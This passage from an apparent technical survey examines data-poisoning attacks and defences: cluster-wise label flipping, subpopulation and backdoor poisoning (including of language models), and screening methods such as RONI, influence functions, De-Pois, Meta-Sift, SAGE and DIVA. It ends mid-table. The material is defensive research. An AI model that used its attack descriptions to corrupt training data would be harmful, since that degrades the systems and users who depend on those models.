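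The first sum stops distant points from influencing the centroid. Suppose the radius is 3 and two examples are at distances of 2 and 5 from the centroid. They contribute 2 and 3 to the loss. If the centroid moves 0.1 towards the further example, that example is still 4.9 away and still contributes 3, so its gradient is zero. In k-means, which minimises squared distances, the further example would have a larger gradient than the nearer one.

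Tavallali and colleagues describe this as excluding malicious samples "on the fly". That description fits an example far from its cluster, but their own attack produces no such examples. It flips the labels of randomly chosen examples within a cluster and leaves their features unchanged, so the flipped examples are no further from the centroid than the rest.

In a cluster where the attack has succeeded, the exclusion applies to the correctly labelled examples instead of the mislabelled ones. Cluster A's centroid now has the label "legitimate", so only the 21 mislabelled emails can pull it towards them. The 19 correctly labelled ones either push it away or have no effect.

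### Choosing the radius

Once the centroid is fixed, the algorithm picks the radius that minimises the number of mismatched labels inside it, plus the number of examples outside it, plus $\lambda r_j$. An example whose label differs from the centroid's adds 1 to this sum wherever it lies, so the only examples that affect the choice are those with matching labels, which add 0 inside the radius and 1 outside.

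For example, a cluster might have four matching examples at distances 1, 2, 2.5 and 6 and two mismatched ones at 3 and 7, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Radius | Matching examples outside | Mismatched examples | $\lambda r$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The best radius is 2.5. It marks both mismatched examples as malicious, along with the matching one at distance 6, because including the matching one would add 1.75 to the penalty and save only 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best radius would be 6, and the mismatched example at distance 3 would pass. The defender has to choose $\lambda$, which sets how isolated an example can be before it is marked as malicious. The calculation is quick because the only radii to check are the distances of actual examples.

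### Removing whole clusters

The last step is the one that can undo the attack. It measures how mixed each cluster's labels are with the Gini index,

$$\text{cost}(S_j) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the cluster's examples with label $c$. The index is 0 for a cluster with a single label and 0.5 for an even split between two. Clusters A and B both score just under 0.50 after the attack, while C scores 0.

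A high score doesn't prove poisoning, because a clean cluster in a region where two classes overlap can score just as high. The index is also 0 when every label in a cluster is wrong, so a low score doesn't rule out poisoning.

The algorithm therefore uses clean validation data to choose a cut-off score for removing clusters. It tries cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05. For each one, it removes all examples in clusters that score above it and trains a new model on the rest. It keeps the cut-off that gives the lowest validation error.

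In the three-cluster example, the result depends heavily on the clean data. Suppose the defender has 16 more emails with verified labels, which is 8% of the size of the training set. Three belong to A, 5 to B and 8 to C. Any cut-off up to 0.45 then removes A and B. Only C remains, so the new model classifies every email as spam.

| Model | Errors on the 200 supplied labels | Errors on the 16 verified labels |
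|---|---|---|
| A and B kept, with their flipped majorities | 48 | 8 |
| A and B removed, everything classified as spam | 50 | 5 |
| Every cluster classified correctly | 52 | 0 |

Scoring the three models on the supplied labels ranks them in reverse order. The poisoned model makes the fewest errors because it predicts the majority label in every cluster, and that label is wrong in A and B. Scoring on the verified labels gives the correct order and supports the removal.

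This problem also extends beyond prototype models. Gupta and colleagues consider any learner that treats each group in the data separately and minimises its training errors. Such a learner gives each group its most common label, so flipping more than half of a group's labels forces the wrong answer. Their theorem allows the attacker $2\gamma n$ flips against a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population from which $n$ training examples are drawn. That is twice the group's expected size, which is enough to flip more than half its labels unless the sample contains at least four times as many members as expected. The attack therefore succeeds with probability at least $1 - \exp(-9\gamma n/5)$.

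Removing a cluster doesn't restore its correct label, however. In the example, A's emails are classified correctly again only because the remaining cluster happens to be spam. B's emails are still misclassified, and the training set no longer contains any legitimate mail. The defender could have done better by using the 16 verified labels to relabel the clusters, since they would have given all three the right label. The procedure can also leave a flipped cluster in place, because removing it doesn't improve validation performance when the nearest remaining cluster has the wrong label too.

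Very small clusters are another difficulty. With a random validation set of 8%, a cluster of ten examples has 0.8 verified counterparts on average and nearly an even chance of having none, in which case the algorithm has no evidence about that cluster.

### The experiments

Tavallali and colleagues used four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, pendigits (digits written with an electronic pen) and satimage (measurements from satellite images). In the main tests, the training set was 20% of each dataset, except for satimage, where they raised the share to 80% because the models overfitted. The attacker always built the clusters from 80% of the data, to imitate someone who knows the best centroids. The attack flipped 5% or 10% of the training labels.

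The experiments compared the cluster attack with random flips and with flips of the examples about which a forest or a boosted group of decision trees was least certain. For each attack, a range of models was trained and the lowest test error any of them achieved was recorded. This is a demanding standard for an attack because it lets the defender pick the best model. The cluster attack caused the highest error or tied with the next best attack. In a few cases one of the others did serious damage, but none did so consistently.

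The defence faced only the cluster attack. Its competitors were models with a reputation for tolerating wrong labels:

- decision trees with two different splitting rules
- AdaBoost, which combines many small trees
- a support vector machine built on k-means centres, with its settings chosen on the clean validation set
- k-means clusters, labelled from the clean validation set

The defence had the lowest test error when the attacker used 30 clusters. When the attacker used 60 smaller clusters, the defence's error was lower than or about the same as the best competitor's. The defence improved the results by up to 2–3% compared with the same prototype model without it.

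The k-means baseline forms clusters from features alone and takes their labels from verified data, so flipped training labels cannot affect it. The defence still beat or matched it, which suggests that the poisoned labels contained useful information that a small validation set could not replace.

The comparison is less fair to the trees and AdaBoost, because the paper doesn't describe using the clean data for them. The comparison also leaves out other filters, such as the neighbours' vote, so the results don't show that removing clusters works better than removing individual points. The paper reports no test of the defence on unpoisoned data.

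### Eighty per cent or seventy

The paper's introduction says the defence can find "up to 80%" of the malicious examples, but the results report up to 70%, with a "true positive" ratio of 50–60%. The supplementary material gives 70% with a ratio of 50%. The figures in the results are the ones to use, though they are the best outcomes across several settings, not averages.

The paper does not define the true-positive ratio. It can't be the share of poison found, because that is the 70%, so it is probably precision. The design of the attack supports this reading, because even a filter that removed exactly the right clusters would have a precision of only about 50%. Removing cluster A discards 21 flipped emails and 19 good ones, a precision of 52.5%. Precision is 51.7% for cluster B and approaches 50% for larger clusters.

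On this reading, a defender with 1,000 examples, 100 of them flipped, would find 70 of the flipped examples in a good case. At 50% precision, the filter would also remove 70 clean examples, or 7.8% of the clean data. That would leave 860 examples, 30 of them flipped, so the poison rate would fall from 10% to 3.5%. At 60% precision, the filter would remove about 5.2% of the clean data.

The clean examples lost are the correctly labelled members of the attacked groups, and they may be the only good examples of their kind. If only a few clusters are marked for removal, a person could review and relabel their examples instead of discarding them.

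### Neural networks and real groups

Tavallali and colleagues claim that their attack can affect any model, but they did not test neural networks, which they excluded as a different kind of model from those they compared. They also describe their work as the first to study label noise in clusters, but *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) had already done so with neural networks.

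In a subpopulation attack, the attacker adds mislabelled examples to one group and tries to leave accuracy on everything else intact. This is narrower than availability poisoning, although an attacker who targets enough groups gets much the same result. On CIFAR-10, adding 126 examples to a clean training set of 25,000 images raised the error on one group to 74%.

Jagielski and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters and measured the damage in the five worst-affected ones. It averaged about 19 percentage points when the attacker clustered the images by raw pixels, and about 33 points when the attacker used a deep layer of a neural network. A defence that groups images by their pixels might therefore miss the groups where an attack does the most damage. Grouping them by the network's own features could help, but Dey and Islam's experiments suggest that training on the poisoned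 labels may distort those features.

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on groups defined by human annotations, such as online comments that mention a particular religion. Larger models were generally more vulnerable. When two thirds of the labels in a group of 314 comments were wrong, accuracy on that group fell by 2 percentage points for the smallest language model and by 82 points for a larger one.

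However, the smallest groups were hard to poison, with an average loss of 4 points on the comments and 9 points on photographs of celebrities. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models did not extend the wrong label across the whole group. People may see such a group as a unit even when its members are scattered in the model's feature space. This is consistent with the results for small clusters, whose members are close together by construction, but it means that a small minority that people recognise is not necessarily an easy target.

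## Screening with data known to be clean

The cluster defence of Tavallali and colleagues needed verified examples because the poisoned model looked best when judged by the supplied labels. The attacker didn't write the examples in a trusted set, so the defender can use them to test models trained on the suspect data or compare suspect examples with them directly.

### Adding one message at a time

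The most direct way to test an example is to train a model with it and another without it, then reject the example if it lowers accuracy on trusted data. Nelson and colleagues called this rule Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) and used it to screen SpamBayes's training mail. For each new message $Q$, it has four steps:

1. Draw a training set $T$ of 20 messages and a validation set $V$ of 50 from mail the defender already holds.
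2. Train one filter on $T$ and another on $T$ plus $Q$, and count each filter's errors on $V$.
3. Repeat with five draws of $T$ and $V$, and average the increase in errors.
4. Discard $Q$ if the average increase exceeds a threshold.

In a small preliminary test, RONI caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. About half of the 50 validation messages were legitimate. On average, each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those figures separates the two groups perfectly, but a defender who had never seen the attack wouldn't know where to set it.

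The tiny training set is essential. In the earlier dictionary-attack example, removing one of the 101 attack emails lowers the uncommon word's raw spam score only from 0.833 to 0.832, because the other 100 remain. A strict leave-one-out test, which removes each example from the full dataset in turn, would therefore make every attack email look nearly harmless. In a trial set of ten legitimate and ten spam messages, where the word occurs in one legitimate message and no spam, adding a single attack email raises the word's raw score from 0 to 0.48. The method works only if the trial set itself is clean.

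Testing every point takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 examples require at least 1,000 retrainings. The SpamBayes version needs five retrainings per message, though each uses only 21 emails. A neural network usually needs far more data to learn anything useful, so each retraining would take much longer. Müller and colleagues warn that the method can also overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features.

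RONI failed against the attack that blocks one expected email because that email was not in the validation set. Screening with trusted data can detect harm only to the kinds of input that data contains. The same problem arose with very small clusters.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate what would happen if the defender removed an example and retrained. Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Removing example $z$ shifts those parameters by approximately

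$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the gradient of the example's loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average loss curves around the minimum. The loss on the trusted set, $L_V$, then changes by about $\nabla L_V^\top \Delta\theta$. A negative change means removing the example should lower this loss, so the example is suspect.

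A simple example is a model that fits a single number to ten readings by least squares, which gives their average. If nine readings are 0 and one is 10, the average is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the average by 0.9, and the true drop is 1. If five readings are 0 and five are 10, the average is 5. The five separate predictions add up to a drop of 2.5, but removing all five 10s lowers the average by 5. Coordinated poison can therefore do more harm than the sum of the individual estimates.

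The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss curves upward in every direction there, and that removing one example moves the parameters only slightly. Deep networks can violate all three assumptions. Early stopping ends training before a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions, which leaves $H$ without a useful inverse. Retraining from a different random start can also produce quite different parameters. For a network with 11 million parameters, $H$ has 121 trillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

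In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a variant called self-influence, which estimates each example's effect on its own loss and needs no trusted set. They used it to choose 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that were meant to be clean. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, about 23% of the chosen images were mislabelled, slightly worse than a random choice. Computing the scores took five and a half hours on top of training the model. These results give little support for using self-influence as a filter, but the test didn't measure how well influence on a trusted set would have worked.

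### Testing a whole source at once

Removing a group of related points has a larger effect than removing one, and requires fewer retrainings, but the defender needs a way to guess which points came from the same attacker. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues use provenance, the record of where each data point came from, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, which extends a method they published in 2017.

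One example is a regulator that collects air-quality readings from sensors around factories. A factory manager can release chemicals near the factory's own sensors but cannot reach the sensors at other factories. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the manager cannot disguise where they came from.

If the regulator has some trusted readings, it groups the remaining readings by source and trains a model with and without each group. It removes a group if leaving it out improves accuracy on the trusted readings by more than a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs the same comparison on groups of trusted data and measures how much accuracy changes by chance. Baracaldo and colleagues ran 20 of these trials and set the threshold one standard deviation above the average change. If the changes are normally distributed, this threshold wrongly rejects about one honest source in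 six, so a defender with many honest sources might prefer a stricter one.

When there are hundreds of sources, removing one may change almost nothing. The defender can instead draw 10 to 20 sources at random, add the one under test, and repeat the comparison several times. This approach would suit the warfarin data from the earlier section on regression, which came from 59 contributors.

In a test on artificial data, ten honest devices supplied 1,000 points and two compromised devices supplied 200. The method needed at least 100 trusted points to do better than no defence. With about 380, it did nearly as well as a model trained on the honest data alone. In a further test with 300 trusted points, it still helped when seven of ten devices were compromised, a case where filters that rely on a clean majority cannot be expected to help.

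Baracaldo and colleagues also used 120 images of handwritten digits, 20 of them poison. With 90 trusted images, the method greatly improved the model, while a calibrated version of RONI needed at least 120 to help at all. However, a defender with 90 to 120 verified images could train on those instead. The method is probably more useful because it reduces computation, since the number of comparisons depends on the number of sources rather than the number of points.

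A second variant needs no trusted data:

1. Split each source's data at random into a training part and an evaluation part.
2. For each source, train one model on all the training parts and another without that source's part.
3. Test both models on the evaluation data from all the other sources.
4. Remove the source entirely if the model trained without it does better.

Excluding a source's data from its own evaluation keeps the source from hiding its own poisoning, but a second compromised source can still hide it. In a simulation of such collusion, removing the first compromised device lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, because the second device had supplied evaluation points that favored the poisoned model. The proposed fix is to recheck the other sources whenever one turns out to be poisoned, which raises the number of tests from $k$ to about $k^2$ for $k$ sources.

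On the digits, this variant helped when one or two of twelve devices were compromised, but not when three were (a poison rate of 25%). The paper's discussion of related work says the variant still helps at 25%, which contradicts the paper's results.

### Comparing examples with a model of clean data

A defender who doesn't know the sources can use the trusted set to learn what clean examples look like. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, do this with generative adversarial networks. Such a network has two parts, a generator that makes artificial examples and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The method has three steps:

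1. Train a network on the trusted examples and their labels, and use its generator to enlarge the trusted set to the size of the full training set. A separate classifier checks that the artificial examples fit their labels.
2. Train a second network on the enlarged set and keep its discriminator, which scores how realistic an example is for its label.
3. Discard each suspect example that scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for the enlarged set.

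For CIFAR-10, the average score was −0.573 and the standard deviation 0.211, so the cut-off was −0.986. The defender doesn't need to know the poison rate or anything about the attack. Chen and colleagues describe the cut-off as a 5% significance level, but only 2.5% of scores in a normal distribution fall that far below the average. The real false-positive rate could be higher, because the discriminator trained on the same examples that set the cut-off.

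According to the abstract, the method compares the predictions of this "mimic model" with those of the protected model. But the procedure does not use the protected model and checks only the discriminator's score.

Three of the four main attacks used to test De-Pois were availability attacks, including label flipping and an attack on regression, and the fourth was targeted. De-Pois's accuracy and F1 score both averaged above 0.9. The F1 score is more informative, because a detector that flags nothing is already 90% accurate when 10% of the data is poison.

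These results required a trusted set equal to 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. According to *SAGE*, both scores fall from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted share shrinks to 0.5%, or 250 images. An F1 score of 0.7 could mean that the detector finds 70% of the poison and 30% of the examples it flags are clean.

Artificial examples can't fully make up for a small trusted set. On a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better, the De-Pois images scored 15.2, compared with 2.1 for real images and 51.0 for images from a simpler generator. If the trusted set lacks some unusual but legitimate kind of example, the generator is unlikely to produce it, and the detector may reject real examples of that kind.

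### Poison in the trusted set

All of these methods assume that the trusted set is clean. Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that rely on a trusted set to see what happens when it isn't clean. The frequency detector looks for backdoored images, MNTD looks for backdoored models, and Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors from a trained model. MW-Net uses trusted examples to set the weight of each training example.

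| Defence | Bad examples in trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Backdoor success | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (guessing gives 50%) | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Backdoor success | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Test accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

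The results in the table are less uniform than the abstract's conclusion that performance "deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% poisoned points in the base set". Contamination ranged from 0.8% to 20%, and only I-BAU's trusted set was less than 1% poison. The four defences that collapsed all deal with backdoors. Only MW-Net was tested against an availability attack, in which 20% of training labels were flipped at random. Even with a fifth of its trusted set mislabelled, it did much better than no defence, which gave an accuracy of 70.0%. Trusted-set defences against availability poisoning may be less fragile than the abstract suggests, though one experiment is weak evidence.

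Checking the data by hand doesn't guarantee a clean set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators and gave each a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. On average, the annotators missed 8.3% of the images with flipped labels and over 86% of those with altered features and correct labels. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images.

With those error rates, the images that pass inspection would contain about 1% poison when labels are flipped and over 9% when features are altered, barely below the original 10%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and all five feature-only attacks were backdoors, so the result may not apply to larger images or to availability poisoning.

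### Selecting a cleaner subset

A defender without verified data could try to extract a clean sample from the suspect dataset. The sample can be much smaller than the dataset, so the method can leave out anything doubtful. Meta-Sift, the method Zeng and colleagues propose, looks for a subset $B$ of the dataset $D$ that solves

$$\max_B \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} \ell(\theta^\star(B); z), \qquad \theta^\star(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} \ell(\theta; z)$$

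The method searches for the subset $B$ of the data for which a model trained on $B$ does worst on the remaining examples. If $B$ is clean and the rest is poison, the model should predict the rest badly. Moving clean examples out of $B$ adds examples that the model predicts well to the rest. $B$ must contain at least half the data and the same number of examples from each class, and the method assumes that most of the data is clean.

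Trying every subset is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1:

1. Train a classifier on all the data for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
2. Go through the data once more in batches. For each batch, make a trial update to the classifier, adjust a small network that turns an example's loss into a weight, and then update the classifier using the new weights.
3. Repeat with different random seeds to get several pairs of classifier and weighting network.
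4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur the images at random, have each pair weight them, and average the weights.
5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

On CIFAR-10, the method chose 1,000 images in about 500 seconds, and none were poisoned under any of the twelve attacks tested, including random flips of 20% of the labels. MW-Net performed about as well with the chosen images as with a separate clean set. When Zeng and colleagues altered the poison to try to fool the selection, the 1,000 chosen images were still clean.

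Simpler methods often did worse than random selection. One of them treats a low loss early in training as a sign of poison, since networks often learn backdoors quickly. With random label flips, about 90% of the images it chose as clean were mislabelled. Label likelihood does the reverse and treats a high loss as a sign of poison, so a defender who doesn't know the attack may not know whether to remove the low-loss or the high-loss images.

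Meta-Sift is better at finding clean examples than at finding poison. When *SAGE* used it in reverse and discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 images, those images included at most 105 of the 500 poison points on average. Meta-Sift's selection of clean examples also becomes less reliable as the chosen subset grows. On a dataset of road signs, the selection stayed highly reliable up to about 5% of the data for the harder attacks.

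A subset chosen this way also can't replace independent verification, because it contains no information beyond the suspect data. It can't show which label is correct in the newsletter example from the section on distance filters, where equal numbers of copies carried each label. In a cluster where most labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples may appear to be the consistent ones. Zeng and colleagues did not test that case.

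### Using a few verified poison points

Someone who checks data carefully enough to certify clean examples may also find some poisoned ones. The defences above don't use the poisoned ones, except perhaps to discard them, but *SAGE* (Similarity-based Approach for Ground-truth-driven Exclusion) uses both kinds. In its main CIFAR-10 tests, the verified set $G$ had only 22 images, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two images known to be poisoned.

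So few images can't train a classifier, so the method relies on similarity. It trains a network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to turn images into lists of features that are close together for images of the same class. It then compares each suspect image $i$ with every verified image $j$ and computes

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two images' features, and $g_j$ is 1 if the verified image is poison and 0 if it is clean. The scale $\tau$, learned during training, controls how much more weight the closest matches get. The detector removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5.

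Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both known poison points, 0.6 to two clean images and 0.2 to the other 18 clean images. With $\tau = 13$, its score is 0.98 and the detector removes it. With $\tau = 3.5$, the 20 clean images together outweigh the two poison points, so the score is 0.47 and the detector keeps the image. The paper's appendix gives both values of $\tau$, to the nearest half, for what appear to be the same settings, so it is unclear which one the tests used.

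In the CIFAR-10 tests with targeted attacks, 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. On average, the detector removed 769 to 995 images, including at least 480 of the poisoned ones. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean, but these made up at most about 1% of the clean data. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% after the removal. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, the detector found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. Four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 worked on 90% to 94% of test images without a defence and still worked on 13% to 46% after the removal.

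Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by as much as 5.1 percentage points in the tests with targeted attacks. The filtering is probably not the main cause, since accuracy fell just as much with a competing defence that removed only about 205 images. Still, a loss of that size would matter to a defender trying to protect ordinary accuracy.

Verification also takes more work than the figure of 22 images suggests. If 1% of the data is poison, an inspector checking images at random would have to examine about 200 on average to find two poison points, and would have to recognise them. Picking the clean examples at random instead of evenly across classes raised the number of clean images lost from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200, although the main results imply losses of 270 to 510 when the examples are spread evenly. The experiments did not test what happens if a poison point ends up among the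 verified clean images.

The paper reports tests only on targeted and backdoor attacks with correct labels, not on availability poisoning. The detector could not catch simple label flipping because its score depends only on the image, so a photograph of a cat gets the same score whether its label is "cat" or "dog". It might find availability poison that alters the images, provided the verified poison points resemble the rest of the poison.

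## Judging a whole dataset at once

The filters described so far return a list of suspicious examples. A non-empty list isn't enough to show that the dataset as a whole is poisoned. The label-likelihood filter, for example, gives a positive poison rate even for clean data.

*Poison is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) proposes DIVA (Detecting Invisible Attacks), which judges whether a dataset as a whole has been poisoned. The defender supplies only the suspect dataset and needs no trusted sample or guess at the poison rate. DIVA instead uses records of what happened when its developers poisoned other datasets.

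### Two accuracies

An availability attack does the most harm when the model looks good to its owner but performs badly on new inputs. DIVA therefore compares two accuracies of a classifier trained on the suspect data. The observed accuracy is how often the classifier agrees with the supplied labels, and the clean accuracy is how often it would be right about new, correctly labelled inputs. The defender can measure the observed accuracy but has to predict the clean accuracy.

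Suppose 200 of 1,000 easy-to-classify emails have the wrong label. If the errors are random, a sensible classifier still learns the right rule, so it agrees with 80% of the supplied labels and classifies 100% of new emails correctly. If an attacker has instead mislabelled every email of one kind, the classifier learns the wrong label for that kind, so it agrees with 100% of the supplied labels but classifies only 80% of new emails correctly. DIVA flags a dataset when the observed accuracy, measured against the supplied labels, is well above the predicted clean accuracy. With a perfect prediction, it would flag the attacker's dataset and pass the one with random errors.

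The example assumes that the classifier doesn't memorise its training data. If it did, noise would look like poison. Chang and colleagues define observed accuracy as accuracy on the training data, but add that one would typically use cross-validation, which avoids this problem when the errors are random.

### Measuring how hard a dataset is

The prediction of clean accuracy starts from complexity measures, which are numbers that express how hard a dataset's classes are to separate. Lorena, Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *How Complex is your classification problem?*, survey these measures and scale them so that higher values mean a harder problem. Three of them show how they work:

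- F1 measures how much the classes overlap on the single most useful feature. (It is unrelated to the F1 score used to rate detectors.) It equals $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the spread between the classes on that feature divided by the spread within them.
- N1 measures how many examples lie on a border. It joins all the examples into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the share of examples that are joined directly to an example of another class.
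- N3 is the share of examples whose nearest neighbour has a different label.

Suppose a dataset contains ten emails, each described only by its number of exclamation marks. The legitimate ones have 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, and the spam has 30, 32, 35, 39 and 44. An attacker relabels the email with 5 marks as spam.

| Measure | Correct labels | One label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| N1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
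| N3 | 0 | 0.20 |

With a single feature, the tree for N1 is a chain that links the emails in order of their number of marks. Before the flip, only the emails with 14 and 30 marks are linked to an email of the other class. After the flip, the emails with 2, 5 and 9 marks are too.

An unpoisoned dataset in which the email with 5 marks really was spam would give the same values. Lorena and colleagues also warn that N1 rises with ordinary label noise. The measures are computed from the suspect data alone, so they have the same limit as in the newsletter example. DIVA can work only if deliberate poisoning tends to produce combinations of values that are rare in unpoisoned data.

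Measures such as N1 and N3 require the distance between every pair of examples. There are about 1.3 million distances for 1,600 examples but 500 billion for a million examples, so very large datasets would need some kind of sampling.

### Learning from other datasets

Chang and colleagues build the predictor in five steps:

1. Collect many datasets for the same type of task, such as choosing between two classes, and split each one into a training set and a test set.
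2. Make several versions of each training set. One is unchanged, some have random label noise, and others have labels flipped by an attack, at a range of rates.
3. Compute 28 complexity measures for each version.
4. Train a classifier on each version and record its accuracy on the clean test set.
5. Fit a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, that predicts the recorded accuracy from the complexity measures.

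This is a form of meta-learning, in which each training example for the predictor is a whole dataset. The predictor has to be trained only once and can then be used on any number of suspect datasets.

DIVA requires clean test sets in step 4, although Chang and colleagues present it as overcoming the need for clean data. The defender, or whoever builds the predictor, needs verified data from other tasks rather than the suspect source. This is an advantage because public datasets are easy to get, but any errors in their labels will carry over into the recorded accuracies.

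Step 2 also takes a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues used their own label-flipping attack, Falfa, which took at most 22 seconds on a dataset about contraceptive choice. An older attack, ALFA, took nearly seven minutes, and an attack on support vector machines, PoisSVM, took over two hours.

The complexity measures correlated strongly with test accuracy on clean artificial datasets, but every correlation was weaker when 30% of the data was poisoned. The predictor's inputs are therefore less informative on poisoned datasets, which it was built to assess.

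Before DIVA, researchers had used such measures to filter out flipped labels and to train classifiers that separate clean datasets from poisoned ones. DIVA instead predicts an accuracy, which also gives an estimate of how much harm the poison does.

### A tolerance smaller than the error

To turn the comparison into a verdict, the defender chooses $\delta$, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy as a percentage of the observed accuracy $a$. If $\hat{a}$ is the predicted clean accuracy, DIVA flags the dataset when

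$$a - \hat{a} > a \cdot \frac{\delta}{100}$$

With an observed accuracy of 90% and $\delta = 5$, the threshold is $90 \times 0.05 = 4.5$ percentage points. The dataset passes if the predicted clean accuracy is at least 85.5%.

The prediction isn't accurate enough for a threshold of 4.5 points. On ten real datasets, its typical error (root-mean-square) averaged 10 to 12 points, depending on the attack. If the errors on clean data are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 11 points, the predicted gap would exceed 4.5 points for about a third of clean datasets, even when the true accuracies are equal. Reducing false alarms to 2% would take a threshold of about 23 points, far more than the 7.6 points of test accuracy that classifiers lost on average when Falfa flipped 10% of the labels.

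Even with a perfect prediction, clean data could fail the check if the defender measured the observed accuracy on the training data, because models usually do somewhat better on examples they have trained on. On the clean Australian credit data, the average training accuracy was 91.5% and the average test accuracy was 81.9%. The gap of 9.6 points exceeds the threshold of 4.6. The yeast data, with 73.5% and 65.8%, would also fail. Cross-validation should remove most of this gap.

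In their main experiments, Chang and colleagues chose a threshold at which DIVA flagged 2% of datasets known to be clean, instead of using the 5% rule. This procedure is better, but a defender who copies it needs clean datasets that are about as difficult as the suspect one.

### Results on real data

The ten real datasets covered subjects such as banknotes, breast cancer, pulsars and speech sounds. Each had 455 to 1,600 training examples and 4 to 40 features, and Chang and colleagues reduced every task to two classes. They tested the predictor on each dataset after training it on the other nine. Its training covered only Falfa and random noise.

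The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned dataset has a larger predicted gap than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. The reported AUC was 0.76 for Falfa, 0.78 for ALFA and 0.60 for PoisSVM.

The result for ALFA is encouraging because the predictor was not trained on that attack. But ALFA and Falfa are fairly similar, since both flip labels to maximise error. PoisSVM, which adds new points to the data, is a harder test.

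Chang and colleagues partly excuse the low score for PoisSVM on the grounds that the attack was weak. With 10% poison, it reduced accuracy by less than 2 points on seven of the ten datasets, and failing to detect such a harmless attack matters little. But PoisSVM did the most damage on the contraceptive data, where it reduced accuracy by 15 points, and the predictor's typical error was also largest there, at 25 points.

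An AUC of 0.76 means that in about one in four comparisons between a poisoned dataset and a clean one, the clean one is ranked as more suspicious. The estimate is rough because the test contained only ten different clean datasets, even though Chang and colleagues repeated the experiments five times. They call the framework "fully-agnostic", meaning it doesn't depend on the type of data, model or attack. The experiments can't establish that, because they involved no images or text, and Chang and colleagues leave other kinds of attack to future work.

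### Results on artificial data

For a larger test, Chang and colleagues generated 50 artificial datasets, poisoned them at different rates, and set the threshold so that DIVA flagged one of the 50 clean versions. They compared DIVA with a detector based on the neighbours' vote, which flagged a dataset when the vote overturned more than a certain share of its labels and had the same false-positive rate.

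DIVA caught 12% of the datasets with 5% poison, 52% of those with 20%, and 66% of those with 40%. The neighbours' vote did slightly better below 20% poison, but only by one or two datasets in 50. At higher rates it got worse, and with 40% poison it caught only 32%, about half as many as DIVA. This is probably because planned flips eventually give whole neighbourhoods the wrong label, so few flipped labels differ from those around them.

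How well a single threshold works depends on the task. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues used 50 easy, 50 normal and 50 hard datasets, sorted by how accurately a support vector machine classified clean test data, and set the threshold to suit the normal ones. On easy datasets, DIVA flagged no clean datasets but caught none of those with 10% poison and only 18% of those with 20%. On hard datasets, it caught 80% of those with 20% poison but also flagged 28% of the clean ones.

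The detection rate on easy datasets was low because the threshold was too high for them. The score itself worked well, with an AUC of 0.94, higher than for normal or hard datasets, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. But to set the threshold by difficulty, the defender would need to know how well a model trained on clean data would do, and the defender doesn't know that.

The neighbours' vote flagged 62% of the clean hard datasets, so it is useless on hard datasets. But on datasets of normal difficulty, it had the same false-positive rate as DIVA and caught more of the poisoned datasets at every poisoning rate up to 30%. When 10% of the data was poison, it caught 60% of the poisoned datasets, while DIVA caught 34%.

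### Telling poison from label noise

In theory, random errors should not affect the comparison of accuracies. To test this, Chang and colleagues added random label noise to the 50 artificial datasets, with and without poison, and kept the threshold they had set on noise-free data. The table gives the share of datasets that each method flagged.

| Label noise | Method | No poison | 10% poison | 20% poison | 40% poison |
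|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DIVA | 2% | 28% | 52% | 66% |
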